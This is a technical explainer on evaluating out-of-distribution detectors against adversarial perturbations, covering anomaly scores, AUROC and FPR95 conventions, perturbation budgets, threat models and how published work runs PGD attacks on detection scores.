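# Adversarial perturbations that evade out-of-distribution detectors: choosing the budget, testing the detector and reading the results

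## Anomaly scores, thresholds and adversarial perturbations

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector estimates whether an input to a machine-learning model is of a kind absent from the model's training data. Engineers add these detectors to systems that analyze medical scans, inspect products or monitor roads, where a confident answer about an unfamiliar input can do harm. People who work on inspection and road scenes usually call an OOD input an "anomaly", and the two terms mean the same thing here. The detector gives each input an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

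An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a model's output wrong. Against an OOD detector, it can lower the score of an anomalous input until the input passes as normal (evasion), or raise the score of a normal input above the threshold (a false-alarm attack).

A segmentation network processing images from a car's camera assigns every pixel to one class from a fixed list, such as the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes. Suppose a crate has fallen off a lorry and lies in the lane. The list has no entry for crates and the network cannot abstain, so every pixel of the crate gets one of the 19 labels. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) gives animals, snow heaps and lost cargo as examples of such objects, and shows a road scene in which the obstacles are missing entirely from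 the segmentation. A detector has to flag the crate from how it affects the network's computations.

### Three ways to compute a score

The simplest setting is a classifier that sorts whole images into $K$ classes. Its last layer produces $K$ numbers called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i(x)}}$$

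Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities as a detector. With the sign arranged so that a higher score means a more anomalous input, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) score is

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c \, p_c(x)$$

A classifier's top probability is a poor guide to confidence in absolute terms, but a detector only needs it to be lower for anomalous inputs than for normal ones. One classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Real digits usually got a higher one, so the score ranked a noise image as more anomalous than a digit about 90% of the time.

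Softmax discards something. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities do not change at all. Logits of (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) both give a top probability of 0.9995, although the classifier found much stronger evidence in the first case. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the overall level:

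$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, often 1. The two sets of logits above now score about −10 and −5, which correctly makes the second input look more anomalous. Liu and colleagues compare a photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, with a house number from another dataset, SVHN. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, and the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six sets of anomalies, at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the share of anomalies accepted fell from 51% with MSP to 33% with energy. On two of the six sets, including SVHN, energy ranked anomalies slightly worse than MSP across all thresholds. *TriScore* (2026) identifies one weakness of energy, which is that some classes have larger logits on all normal data and this offset affects the score. It proposes subtracting the average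 logits first.

The third family looks one layer further back, at the features $f(x)$ from which the network computes its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

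$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales distance relative to normal variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 9. An input 3 units from the mean scores 9 if the difference is along the first feature but only 1 if it is along the second, where normal images often differ from the mean by that much. The classes share one matrix partly because, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) notes, a single class usually has too few examples for a stable estimate of its own.

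The name "Mahalanobis detector" can refer to this formula alone or to a version that also makes a small gradient-based change to each input before scoring and takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers. In one test by Lee and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as normal data and SVHN as anomalies, the distance alone caught 54.5% of anomalies at the threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, compared with 32.5% for MSP. Adding the input change and the weighted sum raised the figure to 96.4%. Anyone who attacks the published detector has to attack those parts too.

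All three are post-hoc detectors: they work on an already trained model without changing its weights. They remain in common use. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) included them among 21 post-hoc detectors tested on 655 images that had been included by mistake in the ImageNet-1k validation set, although they show none of its 1,000 classes. Variants of the Mahalanobis score did best on six of eight classifiers. The best pairing of a supervised classifier and a detector still accepted 64.4% of these anomalies as normal at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. Nobody had perturbed the anomalies to evade detection, so evasion adds to a detection problem that is already unsolved.

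### From a score to an alarm

Practitioners usually choose the threshold using only normal data, because they don't know what anomalies the detector will face. A common choice is the 95th percentile of the scores of held-out normal images, so 50 out of 1,000 such images score above it. This sets the false-alarm rate at about 5%, as long as future normal images resemble the held-out ones, but it doesn't limit how many anomalies the detector misses.

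The share of anomalies that a detector misses at a fixed threshold can vary widely between sets of anomalies. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports a test of ODIN, a detector that builds on the softmax probability, with CIFAR-10 as normal data and one threshold that gave 5% false alarms. ODIN missed 4.3% of the anomalies from a reduced version of ImageNet, 11.4% of those from LSUN (a set of scene photographs) and 50.9% of those from SVHN. Many benchmarks hide this spread because they choose a new threshold for each set of anomalies. A deployed detector has one threshold, and the paper recommends fixing it without looking at the anomalies in the final test.

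The car must locate the crate in the road, so the detector computes a score for every pixel rather than one for the whole image. These scores form an anomaly map with the same height and width as the image. MSP and energy apply directly, since a segmentation network produces a set of logits at each pixel. Thresholding the map flags pixels, and another rule groups connected pixels into objects. To hide the crate, an attacker must lower the scores over a whole region, which changes the optimisation problem.

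### Metrics and their conventions

Take a detector that gives three anomalies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four normal inputs the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, writes it with half credit for ties:

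$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^{+} = S^{-})$$

where $S^{+}$ is the score of an anomaly and $S^{-}$ that of a normal input. The example has 12 pairs. The anomaly at 0.9 beats all four normal inputs, the one at 0.6 beats three, and the one at 0.3 beats two, so AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Chance is 0.5.

Average precision (AP) follows the ranking from the top. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies flagged. With $P_j$ and $R_j$ for precision and recall after the $j$-th distinct score, and $R_0 = 0$,

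$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\, P_j$$

In the example, precision is 1/1 when the first anomaly appears, 2/3 at the second and 3/5 at the third, so AP, their average, is 0.76. If each normal input appears ten times instead of once, AUROC stays at 0.75, but the three precisions become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/23, and AP drops to 0.43. In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which AP approximates, because pixels of a lost crate are rare among pixels of road and sky. On one road-obstacle benchmark they list 15.7% for per-pixel MSP and 95.1% for the best method. They also warn that pixel counts favour large objects, so a detector can miss a small obstacle completely and its score will barely drop.

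FPR95 measures errors at a single threshold, and its two versions can give different values for the same detector. Suppose a test set has 1,000 normal images and 200 anomalies. In the first version, the evaluator picks the threshold that accepts 950 of the normal images and counts the anomalies it also accepts. If there are 60, FPR95 is 30%. In the second, the evaluator lowers the threshold until 190 of the anomalies raise an alarm and counts the normal images that also raise one. If there are 420, FPR95 is 42%.

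Both versions are in use. Liu and colleagues and Rozumnyi and colleagues count accepted anomalies. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count false alarms, as do Shoeb and colleagues for pixels and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) for reinforcement learning. Knowing which class a paper calls "positive" does not always show which version it uses. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, treats anomalies as the positive class, which suggests that it counts false alarms, but it sets the threshold where 95% of normal data is correctly classified. That fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, so the reported figure must be the share of anomalies missed. It is safer to check which set the evaluator held at 95%.

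The sign of the score varies too. Lee et al. and Rozumnyi et al. use scores where higher means more normal, and Liu et al. negate their energy to get the same convention. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC stays the same if the sign is flipped and the positive class is swapped as well. Making only one of these changes turns an AUROC of 0.75 into 0.25. The same mistake is harder to spot in an attack, because the perturbation moves the anomaly's score further toward the anomalous side, so the detector catches it more easily and the result looks like robustness.

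None of these metrics measures how far apart the two groups of scores lie. A detector that gives every normal input 0.49 and every anomaly 0.51 has a perfect AUROC, and so does one that gives them 0 and 1. In the first case, lowering the anomaly scores by 0.03 puts every anomaly below every normal input. The gap doesn't measure robustness either, because rescaling the scores changes it. Robustness depends on how far a permitted change to the image can move the score, and finding that out requires attacking the detector.

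### Perturbations and how to compute them

Write the altered image as $x' = x + \delta$. The attacker may choose any $\delta$ whose size, according to some norm, is at most the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which gives 3,072 values, scaled here from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Shifting them all by the full 8 levels produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, which exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 1. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 stays within that ℓ2 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞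 budget.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They used it to raise a classifier's loss. For evasion under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker puts the anomaly score $s$ in place of the loss and steps downhill:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, s(x^{t})\right)\right)$$

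The gradient $\nabla_x s$ gives the direction in which changing each value in the image raises the score. The attack moves every value by a step $\alpha$ in the opposite direction. If a value ends up more than $\varepsilon$ from its original or outside the valid brightness range, the projection $\Pi$ moves it to the nearest permitted value. For example, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, a value that starts at 100 and always moves down reaches 92 after four steps. The fifth step takes it to 90, and the projection returns it to 92. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the false-alarm attack.

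Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would do little better. But they measured a classifier's loss, and an anomaly score can have a quite different landscape.

Two training methods are common in research on defences. Adversarial training fits a model to inputs that an attack perturbs anew at each training step, so the model learns to keep its loss low on the worst perturbations the attack can find. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, adds examples of anomalies to the training data and trains the model to respond to them differently, for instance by assigning equal probability to every class.

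### Detecting attacks and withstanding them

Papers with "adversarial" and "detection" in their titles often test whether a detector can recognize inputs altered to fool a different component, rather than whether the detector itself can be evaded. Lee and colleagues, for example, also tested their Mahalanobis detector on normal images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier. Against one strong attack, it caught 95.8% of the altered images while accepting 95% of the normal ones. Lis and colleagues ran a similar test on segmentation by regenerating the street scene from the network's labels and checking whether it still resembled the photograph.

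*Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), uses "robust OOD detection" for resistance to inputs that target the detector, and "unified robustness" for methods that handle both ordinary anomalies and attacks on the classifier. An attacker who targets the detector has a different objective from one who targets the classifier. An attack on a classifier starts from an image with a correct label and pushes the prediction away from that label. The crate has no correct label among the 19, and the attacker does not care which one it gets as long as the anomaly score is low, so the attack follows the gradient of that score.

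An OOD detector can fail completely under attack even when its classifier holds up well. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, found that the evidence for some defences of OOD detectors came from attacks on the classifier. When they ran PGD on the detection score itself, with CIFAR-10 as normal data, a budget of 8/255 and perturbations on both normal and anomalous images, almost all earlier defences ranked the images worse than chance. What follows concerns attacks on the detector.

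## Choosing what the attacker may change, and by how much

A detector's measured robustness to attacks on its score depends on whether the attack is meant to hide anomalies or raise false alarms, what the attacker knows, which norm and budget limit the perturbation, and which parts of the image the attacker may change. Security researchers call these choices the threat model. It is best for the tester to write them down before running any attack, since anyone who has already seen the results can pick a budget at which a detector looks good.

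### Direction, knowledge and region

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the two directions of attack with traffic signs. In evasion, the attacker alters a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier then labels it a stop sign. In a false-alarm attack, the attacker alters a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the car takes no action. Which attack does more harm depends on what the system does after an alarm. For the crate in the lane, evasion is the obvious danger. If every alarm triggers hard braking, false alarms are dangerous too, and the tester should run both attacks and report them separately.

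A defence can help against one type of attack and much less against another. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested PRO, a detector that perturbs each input to lower the classifier's confidence before scoring it. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and a budget of 4/255, one version of PRO had an AUROC of 0.72 under the false-alarm attack and 0.41 under evasion. (Their score is higher for normal inputs, so they label evasion "PGD-max".) A tester who ran only the false-alarm attack would have concluded that this detector is fairly robust.

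The attacker may know everything about the system or almost nothing. An attacker with full access has the network's weights and the detector's code, and can compute gradients. One with query access can only submit images and see the scores or alarms. One with no access computes perturbations on another model and hopes they transfer. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested their own defence, ATD, with full access and with none. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.94 without an attack and fell to 0.69 under a full-access attack on both normal and anomalous images. When they computed the perturbations on seven other models instead, using a simpler one-step attack, the AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.93.

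The sensible default is to assume that the attacker has full access, because post-hoc detectors often use networks that anyone can download, and an attacker with full access can do whatever a weaker attacker can. A test with transferred perturbations measures robustness to a narrower set of attacks, and its result should be labeled as a transfer result.

The last of these choices is where in the image the attacker may act. A mask $M$ expresses it, with 1 for every value open to change and 0 for the rest:

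$$x' = x + M \odot \delta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means value-by-value multiplication, so the perturbation becomes 0 wherever the mask is 0. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, use masks like this in adversarial training to keep the important parts of each image intact.

The mask used in a test should match what the attacker controls. Someone who has broken into the camera feed can change the whole image, but someone who paints the crate can change only the crate. A mask that allows changes everywhere except the crate has the advantage of leaving the crate's own pixels unchanged, but it probably makes the test milder. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that, in attacks on classifiers, the part of a perturbation along an object's contour is much more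 effective than the part in the background. Any report should therefore give the share of the image open to change alongside ε.

### How the usual budgets came about

Chen and colleagues allow the attacker any change that preserves the meaning of the image, so that an anomaly remains an anomaly. Nobody can list all such changes, so they used a small ℓ∞ budget as a stand-in, by default 1/255. A shift of one brightness level is very unlikely to alter what an image shows, but it was enough to break the detectors they tested. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the share of anomalies missed by outlier exposure combined with ODIN rose from 4% to 99%.

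A budget that breaks undefended detectors may be too small to test a defence. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that some defences did well partly because they were tested with small budgets. They said earlier researchers had kept the budget small, or had left normal images unattacked, to protect the classifier's accuracy on clean images. They recommended 8/255 for CIFAR-10, arguing that even a budget of that size does not change images perceptibly.

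Adversarial training with a larger budget lowers clean accuracy. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, reports that CIFAR-10 classifiers had a clean accuracy of 87.9% when trained with a budget of 4/255, 79.9% with 8/255 and 67.7% with 16/255. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 as its main budget and reports that training at 8/255 consistently gave slightly lower test performance.

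But this loss of clean accuracy comes from training. Attacking a finished detector at 8/255 doesn't change its clean accuracy, so the loss is a reason to limit only the training budget. The argument about meaning does apply to testing. Both groups agree that an anomaly should still be an anomaly after the perturbation, but they disagree about how large a perturbation can be before that stops being true, which is an empirical question about what people see.

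Budgets differ between fields. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, attack photographs of manufactured parts with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, chosen to keep the perturbations imperceptible. A small budget makes sense for inspection, where the anomaly may be a faint scratch. Stoica and colleagues test at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Testing several budgets is more informative than testing one, but the tester should still name in advance the budget that the claim of robustness will be based on.

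Researchers have also chosen budgets according to difficulty. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested TinyImageNet, a harder dataset than CIFAR-10, at 4/255, after noting that even robust classifiers get less than 20% of its images right at 8/255. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) explicitly chooses ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes to all values, for each adversarially trained classifier so that the attack succeeds neither nearly always nor hardly ever. This works for comparing attacks on one model, but it would be an unfair way to compare models because the more robust ones would face larger attacks. The paper therefore interprets those budgets only within each model. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) calls a fixed budget essential for comparing methods.

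### Why 8/255 does not carry over to larger images

The value 8/255 became familiar through CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and is not a universal limit of human vision. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that the usual budget on ImageNet at the time was 16/255, and calls it doubtful that changes of that size leave the image looking the same.

An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so the total change can grow with the number of values $d$. The largest ℓ2 size occurs when every value moves by the full ε:

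$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon \sqrt{d}$$

For a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, this length is about 1.7, as in the earlier example. The table gives the same calculation for a common ImageNet input size, the size that Cao and colleagues use, and a full Cityscapes street scene.

| Image size | Colour values | Largest ℓ2 size at 2/255 | at 4/255 | at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
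| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 13.9 |
| 2048 × 1024 | 6,291,456 | 19.7 | 39.3 | 78.7 |

A larger image helps the attacker by providing more values to change. For a small ε, an ℓ∞ attack can lower the score $s$ by at most roughly $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x s\|_1$, which adds up the size of the gradient over every value in the image. Gradients per value may be smaller in a larger image, so the effect need not grow in proportion to the number of values, $d$. Still, an ε of 8/255 on thumbnails is a different test of a detector from the same ε on street scenes.

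An ℓ2 budget copied from a small image to a large one can be too small. An ℓ2 change of 1.7 spread evenly over a street scene changes each value by less than a fifth of one brightness level.

Two budgets can also both be described as imperceptible and differ greatly in size. Cao and colleagues describe their ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and their ℓ2 budget of 0.2 this way, and both may well be imperceptible, but the ℓ∞ budget allows an ℓ2 change of up to 3.5, about 17 times the ℓ2 budget. APAE, one of the defended detectors in their comparison, had an average AUROC of 0.30 under the ℓ∞ attack, which is worse than chance, and 0.61 under the ℓ2 attack, which is better than chance.

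Papers also state budgets in different units, with some writing ε = 8 where others write 8/255. Many networks divide each value by a standard deviation before the first layer. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) becomes 0.125 on the network's own scale, so an attack that applies 0.031 there has only a quarter of the intended budget. Cao and colleagues resize every photograph to 256 × 256, so their budget applies to changes in the resized image. An attacker who can alter only the original photograph has to make a change that survives resizing.

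### Attacking both sets, and training at one budget while testing at another

AUROC depends on how anomalies score relative to normal images, so an attack on both sets can lower the anomalies' scores and raise the normal images' scores. Suppose an anomaly scores 0.9, a normal image scores 0.3, and the permitted change can move any score by 0.35. Attacking only the anomaly lowers its score to 0.55, which is still above 0.3. Attacking both also raises the normal image's score to 0.65, so the normal image now ranks 0.1 above the anomaly. If scores move in proportion to the budget, doubling the budget and attacking only the anomaly has the same effect, because the anomaly's score falls to 0.2, which is 0.1 below the normal image's 0.3. Azizmalayeri and colleagues accordingly describe an attack on both sets as effectively doubling the budget.

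In their own results, this approximation holds for one adversarially trained classifier on CIFAR-10 but not for an undefended vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score. For the classifier, attacking both sets at 4/255 gave an AUROC of 0.63, close to the 0.61 from attacking only the normal images at 8/255 and the 0.65 from attacking only the anomalies at 8/255. For the transformer, attacking both sets at 4/255 gave 0.00, while attacking one set at 8/255 gave 0.14 for the normal images and 0.50 for the anomalies. Attacking both sets can therefore lower an undefended detector's AUROC far more than doubling the budget on one set. One possible reason is that the anomalies' scores barely fall beyond a certain point, while perturbing the normal images still increases the error.

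Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider it more realistic to attack only one set of images than to attack both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets, and they are right for a deployed detector. An out-of-distribution image evades such a detector when its score falls below a fixed threshold, regardless of how other images score. Attacking both sets is a useful stress test, but comparing the resulting AUROC with one from an evasion-only test will underrate the detector that was attacked on both sets.

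A defence that uses adversarial training has two budgets, one for training and one for testing, and papers do not always distinguish them. Chen and colleagues use the same symbol for both. They report results at 1, 2, 3 and 4/255, but it is unclear whether they retrained their models for each value. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of their defence, ALOE, rises from 0.73 at 3/255 to 0.76 at 4/255. Every perturbation allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so a fully effective attack on the same model could not produce a higher AUROC at the larger budget. Either the model changed between the two tests or the attack did not find the worst-case perturbations.

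If a defence trained at 1/255 fails at 8/255, that does not refute a claim about 1/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues made their test fairer by retraining the earlier defences at 8/255 before attacking them at that size. Redgrave and Czajka trained at 8/255 and tested at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. A reported result should include both the training and attack sizes, for instance "trained at 8/255, evasion at 4/255".

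### Checking that the anomaly is still recognisable

Azizmalayeri and colleagues support 8/255 with example images from before and after an attack, which they judge to be perceptually similar. Studies with viewers are less reassuring. They measure either whether people notice that an image has changed or whether they still recognise what it shows, and the validity of the test depends on recognition. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an early study of recognition in which 349 people viewed original and altered handwritten digits. The overwhelming majority of the altered digits remained recognisable.

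People notice some of the changes in common use. In a survey by Redgrave and Czajka, participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations but noticed larger ones with some consistency. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on models that process both images and text, viewers tried to find the 25 altered images among 50. They identified 42% at a budget of 16 brightness levels and 27.4% at 8. At 8, they also marked more clean images as altered, so some of the 27.4% was probably guesswork.

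Visibility depends on the attack as well as the budget. In a second experiment in the same paper, viewers saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16 levels. All 40 were altered, but viewers were told that half were and asked to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from two others.

How much a given budget changes an image's appearance also depends on the model under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a strongly robust CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255 and estimated that about 10% of the resulting images no longer fit their original label. The figure is rough because their human evaluation was small, but its direction agrees with earlier work. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019)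 notes that visible artefacts appear when the target is a robust network, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that such images also fool people more easily. An attack has to make more meaningful changes to an image to change a robust model's output. A visibility check on images made against an undefended detector is therefore weak evidence about images made against a defended one.

The worst case when testing an anomaly detector is an attack that removes the anomaly. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* shows an ImageNet photograph of a bobsled in which a perturbation of 16/255 erased the curb beside the track and added faint shapes to the white background. If an attack erases an anomalous object in the same way, a detector that raises no alarm is correct, but the test would count it as a failure.

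Comparing the budget with the anomaly's contrast can identify some of these cases before anyone looks at an image. Suppose a scratch has a brightness of 110 on a flat metal surface with a brightness of 124. With a budget of 8 levels and a mask that covers only the scratch, the attacker can raise the scratch to 118, which is still 6 levels darker than the metal. If the whole image may change, the attacker can erase the scratch by setting both it and the metal to 117. In general, a budget of ε can erase any flat anomaly whose contrast is at most ε if only the anomaly may change, or at most 2ε if the surroundings may change too.

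Everything else needs testing with human viewers. The tester should attack the detector at the largest planned budget, mix the resulting images with unaltered anomalies and normal images, and show them to viewers at the size and for the length of time they would be seen in use. Viewers should first state whether they see an anomaly and what it is, then whether the image looks altered. People overlook some anomalies even without an attack, so the unaltered images provide a baseline. If recognition falls clearly below that baseline, the budget is too large for this kind of anomaly. Small samples can mislead, because even if viewers recognise all of 60 attacked anomalies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

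### Changes that a pixel budget does not describe

Some changes exceed any usual budget but leave an anomaly easy to recognise. If dusk darkens a street scene by 20 levels, a crate in the scene remains obvious, but every pixel value has changed by more than twice a budget of 8/255. If the camera rotates by one degree around the centre of an image 2,048 pixels wide, points near the left and right edges shift by about 18 pixels, and pixel values along sharp outlines change by the full contrast between the two sides.

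A patch is a small area in which the attacker may set any colours, as with a printed sticker. A 50 × 50 patch covers about 0.1% of a 2048 × 1024 image. If all its pixels change from black to white, the change has an ℓ2 size of 86.6, which is larger than an 8/255 change to the entire image can produce.

Raising ε until it covers such cases would also admit perturbations that destroy the scene. A better approach is to limit the quantity that varies, such as the area of the patch, the angle of the rotation or the range of brightness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does this for classifiers by limiting the strength of a transformation directly. For shear, which slants the image, its method certified 76 of 100 images at a strength of 0.1 and only 4 at 0.2. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the method may have run out of time before finding a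 proof. Even so, the steep drop shows that the limit on a transformation needs as much justification as ε does.

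## Attacking the score of a whole image

An attacker who wants to hide an anomalous image has to lower its anomaly score by slightly changing thousands of pixel values. The simplest case is a score that depends linearly on the pixels. Attacks on deep networks mostly repeat the calculation for this linear case many times.

### Why small changes add up

Take a detector whose anomaly score is a weighted sum of the values in the image, $s(x) = w \cdot x$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. If each value may move by at most ε, the attacker does best by moving every value the full distance, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative. The score then falls by

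$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose the image comes from CIFAR-10, so it has 3,072 values, and every weight has size 0.01. With a budget of 8/255, the largest shift is 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. Each value contributes only about 0.0003, but the contributions all have the same sign. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The two perturbations have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size, but the attack moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise typically does. So a detector's tolerance of random noise is poor evidence that it will withstand an attack of the same size.

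The factor of 55 is √3,072, and it holds only if the weights all have the same size. The attacker's advantage over noise grows with the number of pixel values the score draws on, and there is none if the score depends on a single value. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* enlarges CIFAR images to 384 × 384 before attacking them, which gives the attacker 442,368 values and raises the factor to as much as 665. The paper also reports that detection was more robust at lower resolution, which fits the linear argument, though changing the resolution also changes the network's features.

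A deep network's score is not linear in the pixels, but for a small enough change it is nearly so:

$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \nabla_x s(x) \cdot \delta$$

The gradient replaces $w$. In many networks the logits are exactly linear within some region around each image, because the layers only add, multiply by fixed weights and replace negative numbers with zero. The linear approximation becomes inaccurate when the perturbation leaves that region or when the score is curved.

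The Mahalanobis score is curved even if the features are linear. For example, suppose a detector has one class and one feature of variance 1, computed with the weights above. An image whose feature lies 0.5 above the class mean scores 0.25. Based on the gradient there, using the full budget should lower the score by 0.96, to −0.71, which is impossible for a squared distance. The full step actually moves the feature past the mean to 0.46 below it, and the score drops only to 0.21. A step about half as large would have reached 0. PGD addresses this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

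### How published evaluations run the attack

The update must move each anomaly's score toward the scores of normal images, and each normal image's score toward those of anomalies. *RODEO* (2025), which proposes a way to train detectors on anomalies, multiplies the score by +1 for normal images and −1 for anomalies, then always follows the gradient upward. This works only if higher scores mean more anomalous. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, the formula for the Mahalanobis score has a minus sign, which would give anomalies lower values, but the plots show them with higher ones. Anyone who coded the formula and took the direction from the plots would run the attack with the wrong sign. A quick way to catch this error is to attack one anomaly and check that its score moves toward those of normal images.

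Chen et al. and Azizmalayeri et al. start the attack from a random point within the budget instead of from the unaltered image. This helps when the gradient at the unaltered image is zero or misleading. It also allows restarts, in which the tester runs the attack from several random points and keeps the best result for each image.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues use a step size of $2.5\,\varepsilon/N$, where $N$ is the number of steps. At a budget of 8/255, each step is 2 brightness levels with 10 steps and 0.2 levels with 100. The steps add up to 2.5ε, so a value can cross its whole permitted range, which is 2ε wide.

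Even a reasonable step size can overshoot near the end. With steps of a quarter of the budget, the feature in the example above goes from 0.5 above the mean to 0.26 and then 0.02. It then alternates between 0.22 below the mean, where the score is 0.05, and 0.02 above it, where the score is 0.0003. The attack should therefore keep the lowest-scoring image it has found, which may not be the last one.

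The number of steps needed varies by detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that 10 were enough for two adversarially trained defences, while their own ATD needed about 50, so they tested it with 100. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) found that their attacks usually converged within 100 steps, and when one did not, they ran it until the loss levelled off. A tester who only wants the evasion rate at a fixed threshold can stop as soon as the score falls below that threshold. A tester measuring AUROC has to continue, because any further drop can move the anomaly's score below those of additional normal images.

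These evaluations vary widely in effort:

| Evaluation | What the attack optimises | Starting point | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A function of the softmax output, or a weighted sum of Mahalanobis scores | Random, one run | 10 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | The detection score | Random, one run | 10 or 100 |
| *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* | The detection score | Unaltered image | 30 |
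| Sehwag and colleagues | The classifier's loss for a chosen class | Unaltered image | 100 to 1,000 |
| *RODEO* | The detection score | Random, ten restarts | 1,000 |

The last row amounts to 10,000 gradient computations per image, a thousand times as many as a single 10-step run. An attack that uses little compute is enough to show that a detector fails, but a much more thorough attack is needed to support a claim that the detector is robust.

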